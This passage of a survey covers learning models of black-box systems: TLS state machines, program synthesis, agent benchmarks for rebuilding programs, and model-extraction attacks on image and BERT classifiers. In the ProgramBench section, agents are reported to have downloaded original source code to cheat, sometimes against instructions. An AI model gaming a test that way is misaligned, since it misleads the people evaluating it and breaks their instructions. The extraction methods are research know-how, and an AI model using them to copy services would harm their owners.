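- In OpenSSL 1.0.1j, an additional ChangeCipherSpec after the handshake made the server use the same keys in both directions. Version 1.0.1k corrected this.

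Once a TLS connection has closed, every further message gets the same response, so a test can stop there. For one GnuTLS server, this shortcut cut the number of tests from 68,578 to 4,126 and the time from over four hours to 27 minutes, and the resulting model had the same number of states. One library never closed its connections, so the shortcut did not help, and testing it took eight hours.

De Ruiter and Poll point out that their method would miss a back door that opens after, say, 100 repetitions of one message. Counting to 100 takes far more extra states than the two they allowed for. They also say the method would not have detected Heartbleed, an OpenSSL bug in the handling of heartbeat messages, because their inputs varied the order of messages but not their contents.

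Every implementation produced a different model, so a model can also be used to identify the software a server runs. Janssen (2021), in *Fingerprinting TLS Implementations Using Model Learning*, built models for this purpose from more than 200 versions of two major implementations.

### Checking a replacement at Philips

Learned models can also show whether two programs behave alike. Philips needed new software to start and shut down the computers in a radiology system because a hardware component had changed. The new version had to behave identically to the old one from the outside, but the engineers knew their existing tests were far from complete. In *Refactoring of Legacy Software using Model Learning and Equivalence Checking*, Schuts, Hooman and Vaandrager (2016) learned a model of each version with LearnLib and compared the models with a separate equivalence checker.

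Whenever the checker found a sequence on which the models differed, the researchers ran it on both programs. If a program disagreed with its own model, the model was wrong and they learned it again. Otherwise the programs themselves differed, and an engineer had to decide which behaviour was correct. The researchers began with nine inputs and later used all twelve.

| Inputs | Old software: states (learning time) | New software: states (learning time) | Result |
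|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 (9.0 hours) | 3 (0.3 hours) | fault in the new software |
| 9 | 8 (9.0 hours) | 7 (2.3 hours) | fault in the old software |
| 9 | 7 (1.2 hours) | 7 (2.3 hours) | models equivalent |
| 12 | 9 (2.8 hours) | 9 (3.5 hours) | models equivalent |

The new software had confused an ordinary switch-off with two kinds of service shutdown, and the existing tests had not revealed it. The fault in the old software was harder to find. After a particular series of service commands, a flag stayed set and the program stopped responding to the off button. The engineers corrected the old software rather than treating its behaviour as the standard.

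The equivalence checker compares the two models completely, but each model is based on a finite number of tests, so the result raises confidence that the programs match without proving it. At Philips, the comparison was also slow for such small machines, because the researchers had to wait about ten seconds after each input for Windows services to start or stop. Schuts and colleagues contrast this with a printer controller that had 3,410 states and 77 inputs. Learning it took more than 60 million sequences, but each ran in about half a millisecond, so the whole task finished within nine hours. Smeenk and colleagues (2015) report in *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software* that constructing hypotheses was not the main challenge even for this controller.

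### Using what the learner already knows

Recent work has generalised the shortcut for closed connections. In many programs, most inputs are invalid in most states, and an error is final. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) adapts L# to stop each query at the first error. The adapted algorithm can also use a small reference automaton that describes which sequences do not lead to errors, and skip the rest.

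With a perfect reference, the adapted algorithm learned the full model of a 115-state ASML component using an average of 8,368 input symbols. Ordinary L# had found only 27 states when it reached the limit of one million symbols, and the version that only stopped at errors had found 73. However, the researchers extracted the perfect reference from a model of the component they already had, and they acknowledge that nobody is likely to have one for such a system in practice. For TLS, they wrote more cautious references by hand from the public specification, and these also reduced the work.

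Using a wrong reference can be worse than having no reference. When the researchers gave incorrect or incomplete references to the variant that assumes its reference is perfect, at least 95% of its runs ended with a wrong model.

This research usually studies open-source implementations, but some researchers are trying to learn from live systems. In *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025) turn to servers on the internet, which the learner cannot install on its own machine or run as thousands of copies side by side.

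### Where the method breaks down

L* treats inputs as unrelated symbols, so it is a poor choice for programs that process data. The parcel depot's program has one state and 100 possible weights. L* would try every weight after every other weight, 10,000 pairs, to check that earlier parcels do not affect later results. A learner who assumed a single cut-off needed six queries. For a program that reads 64-bit numbers, L* could not fill in even the first row of its table.

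The usual remedy is a translation layer between learner and target, like the one that turned "Finished" into a network packet. It groups many concrete inputs into a few abstract ones and simplifies the outputs in the same way. The learned machine copies the target only at that level of detail. A seven-state model of a TLS server predicts what kind of message comes next, but it cannot encrypt anything. Register automata, which add a few stored values to the states, can recover some of the lost detail.

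Some targets have no finite model even after simplification. OpenSSL stored the heartbeat requests that arrived during the handshake and answered them all afterwards. Modelling this requires a different state for every number of stored requests, so de Ruiter and Poll had to leave heartbeats out.

Timing matters because the learner treats silence as an output. If it stops waiting too soon, it records "no response" and then mistakes the late reply for an answer to its next message. The TLS implementation miTLS seemed to behave at random for this reason until de Ruiter and Poll lengthened the wait to 1.5 seconds. L* assumes that the same sequence of inputs always gives the same outputs, so if a target really is random, the learner can mistake one chance difference for proof of a new state. Versions of the algorithm exist for nondeterministic machines and for machines with timers, but they learn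 different kinds of model.

Every output query starts with a reset. Resetting is easy for a program on the learner's own computer but may be impossible for a shared online service whose database keeps every change. Vaandrager and colleagues mention an algorithm by Groz and colleagues that works without resets, using input sequences whose outputs show which state the target has ended up in. It performed about as well as a version of L* on standard benchmarks, though the work it required could vary greatly between models of similar size and structure. It also cannot undo a permanent change. If three wrong passwords lock an account for good, for example, the learner can never return to the earlier states to explore them.

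## Writing new source code that reproduces observed behaviour

L* would have to try every parcel weight, whereas a programmer would write a line of code that compares or adds numbers. Program synthesis automates writing that code. A synthesiser searches for source code that meets a specification, in this case a set of input-output examples from the target. Traditional synthesisers write short programs in small, purpose-built languages. Language-model agents now attempt whole applications in ordinary programming languages, but without the guarantees that a small language makes possible.

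### Choosing among programs that fit

Suppose the depot has a second program, which prints the postage *f*(*w*) in euros for a parcel of *w* kilograms. The learner has seen that *f*(4) = 5 and *f*(12) = 9.

A synthesiser first needs a space of candidate programs. Suppose this space contains two kinds of tariff, with whole numbers throughout. A tariff can charge a base fee plus a fixed amount for each kilogram above a threshold, or one fee below a cut-off weight and another at or above it. The synthesiser searches this space and finds eleven programs that fit both examples.

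| Candidate | 4 kg | 12 kg | 11 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 1·max(0, *w* − 8) | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 + 2·max(0, *w* − 10) | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 + 4·max(0, *w* − 11) | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 if *w* ≥ 12, else 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 if *w* ≥ *c*, else 5 (seven programs, *c* = 5 to 11) | 5 | 9 | 9 |

These candidates fit the examples equally well, so the synthesiser also needs a rule for choosing between them. Most rules favour simple programs. "9 if *w* ≥ 12, else 5" contains no arithmetic, so such a rule might well select it over "5 + 2·max(0, *w* − 10)". For a 40 kg parcel, the first program charges 9 euros and the second 65.

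In 2011, Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft Research described a program synthesiser for spreadsheets that became Excel's Flash Fill feature. If a user types "M. Keller" next to "Maria Keller", the synthesiser looks for a text-processing program that turns the full name into the shortened one. One candidate takes the first letter of the first word, adds a full stop and a space, and appends the last word. Another always writes "M. " before the last word, which would turn "Jon Abbott" into "M. Abbott". An enormous number of programs can fit a single example, so Gulwani's algorithm stores them in a compact shared form and ranks them. The user can correct any wrong entry in the resulting column, which gives the synthesiser another example.

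### Asking where the candidates disagree

A learner with black-box access can do better than wait for corrections. In 2010, Susmit Jha, Gulwani and two colleagues published a method called oracle-guided synthesis, in which the "oracle" is the target. The synthesiser finds a program *P* that fits the examples so far, and then asks a constraint solver for a second program *P*′ that also fits, together with an input *x* on which the two disagree:

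$$P'(x_i) = y_i \text{ for every example } (x_i, y_i), \quad\text{and}\quad P'(x) \neq P(x).$$

Such an *x* is a distinguishing input. The synthesiser sends it to the target and adds the answer to the examples. Any answer eliminates at least one of the two programs. The L# algorithm does much the same when it sends a sequence on which two possible states differ.

For the depot, let *P* be "5 + 2·max(0, *w* − 10)" and *P*′ be "9 if *w* ≥ 12, else 5". They agree on every parcel up to 10 kg and at 12 kg, so querying those weights can't distinguish them. At 11 kg, *P* gives 7 and *P*′ gives 5. The target returns *f*(11) = 7, which eliminates *P*′ and, as the table shows, the other nine.

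The solver now finds no second program that fits, so the synthesiser stops. It has proved that *P* is the only program in its space that fits, but the target may not be in that space. If the depot caps postage at 25 euros, the copy overcharges every parcel above 20 kg, and none of the three examples reveals the cap. Adding capped tariffs to the space would make the solver propose heavier parcels, but the search would be slower and need more queries. Jha and colleagues applied their method to small targets, including obfuscated fragments of malicious software, which they ran as the oracle to synthesise a clean version.

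### Rebuilding whole programs

Nobody can search the space of all programs the size of SQLite in this way, and no solver can find the inputs on which the surviving candidates disagree. So a language-model agent (a model that runs terminal commands in a loop and reads the results) has to guess what the target might do and choose queries that test the guess.

ProgramBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, measures how well agents can write new source code that reproduces a program's observed behaviour. Its 200 tasks come from open-source projects, mostly written in Rust, Go, C or C++. The median project has 8,635 lines of code, the smallest 212 and the largest 2.7 million. The agent gets the compiled program, its documentation, and sample files it could not easily make itself, such as images. It works offline, may write the copy in any language, and has up to 1,000 steps and six hours.

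A different agent, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the hidden tests. It could read the source code and kept adding tests for lines that its earlier tests had not reached. About a fifth of the tests came from the projects' own developers. The researchers discarded any test that the original program did not pass consistently or that a dummy program could pass, which left 248,853. One test for the compression tool zstd compresses random bytes, alters one byte of the result, and checks that the program detects the damage.

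The nine models came from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Yang and colleagues call a task "resolved" if the copy passes every test and "almost resolved" if it passes at least 95%.

| Model (May 2026) | Resolved | Almost resolved | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% | 48.5% |
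| GPT 5.4 | 0% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 30.0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0% | 0% | 16.9% |
| GPT 5 mini | 0% | 0% | 15.9% |

The zeros look worse than they are, because a single failed test leaves a task unresolved. If a copy had a 99% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests, it would pass them all about once in 2,300 attempts. Even at 99.9% per test, it would succeed less than half the time. Real tests are not independent, so this only illustrates how strict the criterion is. The average pass rate can make a copy look better than it is, since the copy can pass most tests while missing something its users depend on. Yang and colleagues recommend using the average only to compare models.

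In 98.1% of runs, the agent submitted its work before it reached any limit. GPT 5.4 typically used 17 commands and wrote nearly all its code in one step, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically used 868 commands. The number of calls to the model correlated only weakly with the number of tests passed (0.27). Copies that passed at least three quarters of their tests had a median of 1,173 lines of code, compared with 3,068 in the originals, probably partly because the copies lacked some features.

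Yang and colleagues did not test human programmers, but they guess that an average task would take a person or team days, weeks or even months. In the forum debate over the benchmark, a software engineer who had tried similar tasks by hand doubted he had ever matched a program completely. Another participant argued that some tests are unfair because the suite for seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, uses two subcommands missing from the supplied documentation. Yang and colleagues had audited all 200 tasks and reported no such case. They also argue that an agent can discover any tested behaviour by running the same command, but the agent must first think of that command.

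GPT-5.5 was the first model to resolve a task. It did so at two settings of reasoning effort, writing the copy in C at one and in Python at the other. Lieret added that at the highest setting it beat Claude Opus 4.7 on every measure. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) later reported that GPT-5.5 passed 59.0% of tests on average, almost resolved 1.5% of tasks and fully resolved one task in 200. These scores are for models from the first half of 2026, and later models may score higher.

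### Separating observation from coding

Chen and colleagues suspected that agents start writing code before they understand the target. One example is gomplate, a program that fills in text templates. Its introductory file, the README, shows a few uses and refers readers to a website for the rest, but the program also has functions for mathematics, networking, encryption and many other tasks. GPT-5.5 obtained the full list of function groups at its fourth step. It did not mention six of them in the next 25 steps and left them out of the copy, which caused the copy to fail 126 tests.

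The SpecFirst system divides the work between two agents that use the same model. The first agent only investigates the target program. It tries inputs at the edge of the permitted range, provokes errors, combines options, and compares the outputs of similar inputs to determine the exact format. It records what it learns in a specification with headings such as "Flags", "Error patterns" and "Edge cases". The second agent writes the program from this specification, and can still query the target if something is unclear.

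SpecFirst raised the average pass rate for all four models on the full set of ProgramBench tasks.

| Model | One agent | SpecFirst | Extra cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | 59.0% | 65.1% | 130% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | 56% |

With GPT-5.5, the share of tasks almost resolved rose from 1.5% to 6.5%. Chen and colleagues also recorded which lines of the original program ran during the agents' queries. A single agent's queries ran 49% to 55% of the lines, and the two SpecFirst agents' queries together ran 58% to 60%.

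The extra cost makes it harder to attribute the better results to the specification itself. Chen and colleagues reply that the single agents all stopped by choice, so a larger budget would not have helped them. Depending on the model, the median run used between 2% and 18% of the permitted steps. But more steps might still have helped, even though the agents chose to stop early. A better control would have been a second agent told to review and extend the first one's code without a specification.

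To find out why copies failed, the researchers examined 50 failed tests from SpecFirst runs. In 40% of cases, the specification omitted the relevant behaviour or described it wrongly or too vaguely. In 52%, the specification was correct but the second agent wrote faulty code, for instance code that accepted an option and then ignored it. The remaining 8% came from the test environment. So even a learner that has observed the right behaviour may fail to reproduce it. This problem hardly arises for L* or a tariff synthesiser, because they only produce copies that fit the recorded answers.

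### Rebuilding an application from its screen

ProgramBench targets mostly return text, which an agent can compare character by character, but most people use software through windows and buttons. *SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to rebuild 28 websites and 26 Android apps, including Trello, Google Maps and Minesweeper. The agent receives screenshots and can click, tap, scroll and type, but it gets no manual and cannot inspect the page's code or network traffic. It explores the application for as long as it chooses, then writes a replica and checks its own work.

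The researchers wrote 1,446 hidden requirements, each with a series of steps and an expected result. Roughly one in five also requires a change to persist after a reload or restart. They excluded anything that one machine cannot reproduce, such as payments or collaboration between users. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was not one of the systems tested, tries every requirement on the replica and grades the result. Full success earns 1 point, partial success 0.5, a placeholder (such as a button that looks right but does nothing) 0.25, and a broken feature 0. Layout and wording do not affect the grade, so the standard is looser than that of ProgramBench, which compares outputs exactly.

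The main results cover 42 of the 54 applications, with one run per system on each.

| System | Average credit | Fully reproduced | Placeholder or broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 0.530 | 22.9% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek Harness with V4.1-Flash | 0.472 | 18.9% | 35.2% |
| ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.362 | 13.5% | 47.1% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Sol | 0.352 | 13.4% | 55.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 0.277 | 5.2% | 60.5% |

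Xu and colleagues call the average credit "weighted fidelity". It measures how much of a checklist the replica satisfies, not how often the replica agrees with the original program on a sample of inputs. Partial credit also inflates some scores. Placeholders alone supply almost a fifth of the credit that Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Sol each receive.

On the websites, browsing and navigation earned the most credit (0.487 on average) and automated or recurring actions the least (0.058). A user can see a menu immediately, but has to set up and trigger an automation rule to see its effect. Only two applications had automation requirements, and these made up 26 of Trello's 36 requirements, so the low score may reflect Trello more than automation in general. Human experts reviewed only 20 samples of the judge's work and agreed with more than 95% of the judgements.

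### What the agent knew already

None of these scores measures learning from behaviour alone. ProgramBench gives agents the manual and help text, which describe some of what the program does. This is realistic, because anyone copying a published program can read its manual. But Yang and colleagues kept the documentation in both variations they tried, so their results don't show how much an agent learned from reading it and how much from running the program. Xu and colleagues removed the manual, but the labels on an application's menus and buttons also explain some of what it does.

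A model may also have memorized the original source code. The ProgramBench projects are public, half of them have more than 2,000 "stars" (bookmarks by users of the code-hosting site GitHub), and their median age is 7.9 years, so their code very probably appeared in the models' training data. If a model is reproducing memorized code, its score is weak evidence of how well it would copy a private program that was not in its training data. The tests taken from the projects' own suites may also have been in the training data.

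Models can recognise some of the targets. In early trials with internet access, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes worked out from a program's help text which project it came from, then downloaded the source code. Yang and colleagues later ran four models with internet access and told them not to do this. Nine language-model judges reviewed each run, and a majority flagged cheating in 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini.

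In most violations by the three models other than GPT 5 mini, the agent looked up source code, either directly or through tools that install software packages. The exact rates are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks. They disagreed, for example, about an agent that read the code of other libraries its target relied on. The researchers blocked the internet altogether, which stops an agent from downloading the code, though it may still remember it.

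Their one test for memorisation was to forbid the agent from using the original's programming language. A model that relied on reciting source code should then do worse. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 scored noticeably lower, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other four models hardly changed.

This is weak evidence either way. Agents had already chosen a different language in half of the ordinary runs, so for many tasks the rule changed nothing. The two Opus models normally favour Rust and Go, which most of the original programs were written in, and their scores may have dropped because they had to work in a language that suited them less. An unchanged score does not rule out memorisation, since a language model can translate memorised code from Rust into Python. It may also have memorised a program's error messages and quirks from manuals and online discussions, which would help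 in any language.

The figures on exploration suggest that prior knowledge contributes. Even with SpecFirst, about 40% of the original program's lines never ran during the agents' queries. To reproduce behaviour that depends on those lines, an agent must have used the documentation, general knowledge of similar programs, or memory of this one. In SWE-Recreation, a second judge found evidence that Kimi K3 had explored the feature for only 37.7% of the requirements, and the replicas earned an average credit of 0.598 on those requirements. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that around half of its total credit came from requirements with no sign of exploration. The judge saw only a sample of screenshots and will have missed some exploration, but an agent that has read about thousands of calendar apps can also guess what a "repeat weekly" button does without pressing it.

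Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their targets may have appeared in training data. A cleaner experiment would use unpublished programs, or programs written after the model's training ended, and run each task with and without the manual.

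## Training a substitute on a model's answers

A language-model agent that rebuilds SQLite writes code, which a person can read and correct. Nobody can write down the rules an image classifier uses to tell a finch from a sparrow, so someone who wants to copy the classifier usually trains a second model on its answers. This is distillation under worse conditions than Hinton and colleagues had, because an outsider normally doesn't own the original network or have its training images.

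### The query-and-train loop

Suppose a target sorts photographs into ten classes and the learner can send at most 10,000 queries. The learner sends 2,000 photographs, records the answers and trains a substitute model on them. It keeps another 1,000 photographs out of the training to use as a test. If target and substitute choose the same class for 850 of these, the substitute's fidelity on photographs of this kind is 85%, give or take about two percentage points. The learner uses the result to choose the next batch, for example by sending more pictures from the classes where the two models disagree most. It then retrains the substitute on all the answers so far and repeats the test, continuing until the copy is good enough or the queries run out.

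Test queries use up the query budget like any others. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, recommend counting them towards an attack's total. Testing serves the same purpose here as conformance testing does for L*, but a mismatch is less useful because L* can turn a counterexample into a new state, while a substitute model only gains one more training example.

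### What each answer teaches

To train the substitute, the learner needs a measure of how far its answers are from the target's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their output probabilities. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that target and substitute give each class after dividing their logits by a temperature *T*, as Hinton and colleagues did. The distillation loss is then

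$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. Training adjusts the substitute's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the queries. Many papers instead minimise the cross-entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ. It differs from *D* only by a term that depends on the target alone, so the effect on the substitute is the same.

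The learned parcel sorter gave "heavy" a probability of 56% at 41 kg. If a substitute gives it 90%, the loss at *T* = 1 is about 0.4, and training will pull the 90% down. With hard-label access, the learner has to treat "heavy" as 100% certain, so training would push the substitute's 90% up, further from the sorter's 56%.

A learner can still use a temperature when a service returns probabilities but hides its logits, because dividing the logits by *T* has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling so that they add up to 1. At *T* = 2, probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% become roughly 70%, 22% and 7%. Jagielski and colleagues used a temperature of 1.5 in their largest attack, after trying values at random.

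Probabilities also carry more information than labels. A label chosen from ten classes carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Ten whole percentages that add up to 100 have about 4.3 trillion possible combinations, so they can carry at most about 42 bits. The actual gain is usually smaller, because an answer of 99% for one class adds little to the label.

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, measured the difference on a classifier with 256 kinds of object. Copies trained on labels alone kept 76% to 84% of the original accuracy. With the two highest probabilities they kept 91%, with the top five 96%, and with all the probabilities rounded to two decimals 99%. A company that rounds its answers therefore makes copying hardly any harder, and even one that returns only labels does not stop it. (Some defences add noise to the answers instead, which a later section covers.)

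### Sending unrelated photographs

The best inputs would resemble those the target was built for, but a learner may not have any or may not even know what the target's classes mean. To test this situation, Orekondy and colleagues trained four image classifiers as targets and sent each one 60,000 photographs drawn at random from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 everyday categories.

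| Target's task | Classes also in ImageNet | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% |

The copy of the bird classifier learned to recognise species even though most of them never appeared in its training data. That data included pictures of things other than birds, which the original classifier had labelled with probabilities for 200 bird species. These labels were still useful for training because the probabilities depend on features such as colour and texture, which real birds also have.

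Orekondy and colleagues also built both targets and copies from networks already trained on ImageNet, so a copy could recognise feathers and beaks before the attacker sent the first query. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) describes a later evaluation in which the attack also worked when the copy and the target had different architectures, provided that both had been pre-trained in this way. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) adds that the attack also assumes that the service returns the complete set of probabilities and that the attacker has unlimited memory and computing power.

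These results also do not measure fidelity. The accuracies are consistent with the first copy in the table agreeing with its target on anywhere from 54% to 97% of the test images.

Orekondy and colleagues also tried choosing the photographs adaptively. Their algorithm kept a preference score for each category and raised it whenever photographs from that category produced a reward. When the pool included the target's own training images, the copy of the bird classifier reached the same accuracy with 10,000 queries as it did with 60,000 randomly chosen ones. With ImageNet alone, the gains were small, and the copy of the eye-disease classifier got worse.

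The most useful reward in the larger pool favoured pictures that the target classified with confidence. At the parcel depot, the learner did the opposite and queried weights near the suspected cut-off. Every weight is a sensible input for the depot's program, but when a bird classifier has low confidence about a photograph, the most likely reason is that the photograph does not show a bird.

Finally, they copied a commercial service that describes faces. They spent 30 dollars on queries, which bought between 15,000 and 30,000 at the prices of the time. The copies reached 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy. The researchers had no independent test set, so they used the service's own answers on about 5,000 images, after screening those answers by hand. The result therefore mixes accuracy and fidelity.

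### Making up the inputs

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, had neither a large collection of images nor access to probabilities. They wanted to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model give the wrong answer. The known methods for finding such changes required a model's parameters, so they trained a substitute whose parameters they knew and hoped that adversarial examples for it would also work on the target.

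They started with a handful of images, such as ten of each handwritten digit, and let the target label them. After training a first substitute on these, they made a new image from each old one:

$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{sgn}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]\big).$$

Here *Õ*(*x*) is the label the target gave to image *x*, and *J* measures how strongly each pixel affects the substitute's score for that label. Each pixel moves up or down by a fixed amount *λ*, depending on the sign of its effect. The new images thus lie in directions in which the substitute's output changes quickly, where labels from the target are most useful for teaching the substitute the target's decision boundaries. The target labels the new images and the cycle repeats. The collection doubles each time, so 100 images grow to 6,400 after six rounds. When the researchers sent images of random noise instead, the substitute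 failed to learn.

They tried the attack on classifiers that three online services had trained for them. MetaMind's misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. The substitutes' weak points therefore matched the targets', which is a narrower achievement than copying the targets. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, notes that copies made in this way classify ordinary images much less accurately than those from other attacks, and *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) adds that the method succeeds only on small datasets.

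In 2021, Jean-Baptiste Truong and colleagues published an attack that needs no real images because a second network, the generator, creates the inputs. The learner trains the generator to produce images on which the target and substitute disagree, and trains the substitute to agree with the target on them. To improve the generator, the learner must know how a small change to an image would alter the target's answer. With black-box access, the learner can find this out only by sending slightly altered versions of the same image, which takes a great many queries.

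Truong and colleagues tested this on two standard collections of small colour pictures. Their copy reached 99% of the target's accuracy on SVHN (photographed house numbers) after 2 million queries, and 92% on CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle) after 20 million. Orekondy and colleagues reported that image services charged $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries; at that rate, 20 million queries would have cost $20,000 to $40,000.

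Attacks that use made-up inputs can cost much less when the target and the copy are built on the same pre-trained model. In 2020, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues attacked language classifiers built on BERT, a model that Google had trained on a large amount of text and released publicly. The targets did tasks such as answering questions about a passage or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The queries were random sequences of words, arranged by a few simple rules for each task, and the copies also started from a public pre-trained model. With a few hundred dollars' worth of queries, the copies performed only slightly worse than the targets. The copies got most of what they needed to know about English from BERT, so they only had to learn the task from the targets' answers.

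### Having the right images without their labels

Jagielski and colleagues considered a learner who has plenty of suitable images but wants to get as few answers from the target as possible. They gave the learner all of the target's training images, without the labels, and used MixMatch, a technique that trains the substitute on the target's answers for a few images and on the substitute's own guesses for the rest. The table gives the substitutes' accuracy with and without MixMatch.

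| Target | Method | 250 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (97.4% accurate) | answers only | 79.3% | 94.3% |
| | MixMatch | 95.8% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (95.8% accurate) | answers only | 53.4% | 86.5% |
| | MixMatch | 88.0% | 93.3% |

On both tasks, MixMatch with 250 queries beat ordinary training with 4,000. With 4,000 queries on CIFAR-10, it reached 97% of the target's accuracy, using one five-thousandth of the queries that Truong and colleagues needed to reach 92%. The two studies attacked different targets, but a gap this large must come mostly from the images, which let a learner gain much of the target's knowledge without querying it.

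### Why a well-trained copy still disagrees

The 93.4% fidelity mentioned in the first section comes from another experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, in which the attacker knew everything except the random choices made in training, which are the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Both affect the model's final parameters.

They argue that if a learner trains two substitutes on exactly the same answers and the two disagree about a new input, at least one of them must differ from the target there. The learner cannot tell which one from the recorded answers. To see how often such disagreements happen, they varied the two sources of randomness separately, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

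| Inputs | Same starting parameters and order as the target | Both different |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% |

Matching the target's random choices raised fidelity on the test images by only 0.3 points, and matching just one of them did not help, so these choices cannot be the whole explanation. Jagielski and colleagues point to the graphics processors, which do not perform every calculation exactly the same way each time. Another cause is probably that the copy learned from the target's answers while the target had learned from the original labels, so the two networks were fitting slightly different data whatever random numbers were used.

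The 93.4% figure is specific to this experiment. The target was right on only about 90% of the clothing pictures, so there were many doubtful cases on which the copy could disagree with it. On the easier house numbers, the MixMatch copy with 4,000 queries reached 97.6% fidelity, but it repeated at most about 60% of the target's mistakes. This limit follows from their error rates on the test images, 2.6% for the target and 2.9% for the copy, and from the 2.4% of images on which they disagreed.

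The lower rows of the table matter more to someone who needs functional equivalence. On inputs other than ordinary images, the copies agreed with the target only about two-thirds of the time, because the training answers had barely constrained their behaviour there. Learning methods that rely on averages over the data, as standard training does, also face a theoretical limit. To copy a deep network with random parameters, they need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of layers. This may not hold for trained networks, whose parameters are not random. An attacker can also avoid the limit by calculating the parameters directly, as the next section describes.

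Many different models fit the same answers about equally well. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) studies this by extracting one copy of a target model and making variants of it, each with between 1% and 10% of the network's units randomly switched off. There are 5,000 variants at each of ten settings, or 50,000 per dataset.

### How the assumptions decide the result

Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that few of their results were comparable. They sorted the attacks by what the attacker knows. The attacker's images may come from the same source as the target's training data, from a different source for the same task, or from an unrelated task, or they may be artificial. The target may return labels, probabilities, or explanations of its answers, such as a map of the most influential parts of the picture. The attacker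 may use the target's architecture or a different one.

This makes 24 combinations. The most common one contained at most 11 of the 47 papers, and a quarter of the combinations contained none. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that comparing two attacks is only meaningful within the same combination. In the CIFAR-10 results above, for example, Truong's generator solves a harder problem than MixMatch, but a reader who didn't know which images the learner had would conclude that MixMatch is thousands of times more efficient.

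The categories are not always clear. Some attacks count as "data-free" because the substitute never trains on a real picture, but the generator that makes its training images may have been trained on millions of real ones. Pre-training causes the same problem on a larger scale. Only 18 of the 47 papers state whether the substitute started from pre-trained parameters, and only seven do so for the target, so readers often cannot tell how much of a copy's success came from the queries.

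Attackers in these experiments also tend to have better data than a real outsider would. In the 2026 experiments on model multiplicity, the researchers split each dataset into 60% for training the target, 20% for the attack and 20% for testing, so the attacker's images come from the same source as the target's. This is a reasonable way to study a worst case, but it is little help in judging an attacker who has to collect the images. Oliynyk and colleagues think the most realistic case is perhaps an attacker who has images of the right kind from a different source, and researchers have studied this case least.

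Most of the evidence also comes from easy targets. Of the 47 papers, 45 used CIFAR-10 or small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Success on these may not carry over to harder tasks. One attack that sends random noise works on classifiers of handwritten digits but fails on CIFAR-10. None of the 47 papers attacked a vision transformer, a type of network already among the most accurate on CIFAR-10.

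The papers also differ in what they measure. Many report accuracy without fidelity, but Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting both, along with the target's own accuracy. Some papers, including the one by Papernot and colleagues, instead report how often adversarial examples made with the copy also fool the target. These rates depend heavily on how much the attacker may alter each picture, and that limit ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 in the papers that reported them.

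A copy's accuracy also means little unless we know how well the attacker could have done without the target. Jagielski and colleagues made this comparison when they attacked an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They sent it about 130,000 ImageNet photographs and trained a large network on the answers. The correct class was among the copy's five best guesses for 84.8% of the test images. The same network trained on ImageNet's public labels for those photographs scored 83.5%, so access to the target added 1.3 percentage points. The target scored 97.2%. With all 1.3 million photographs, the copy scored 94.3% and the network trained on public labels scored 93.7%.

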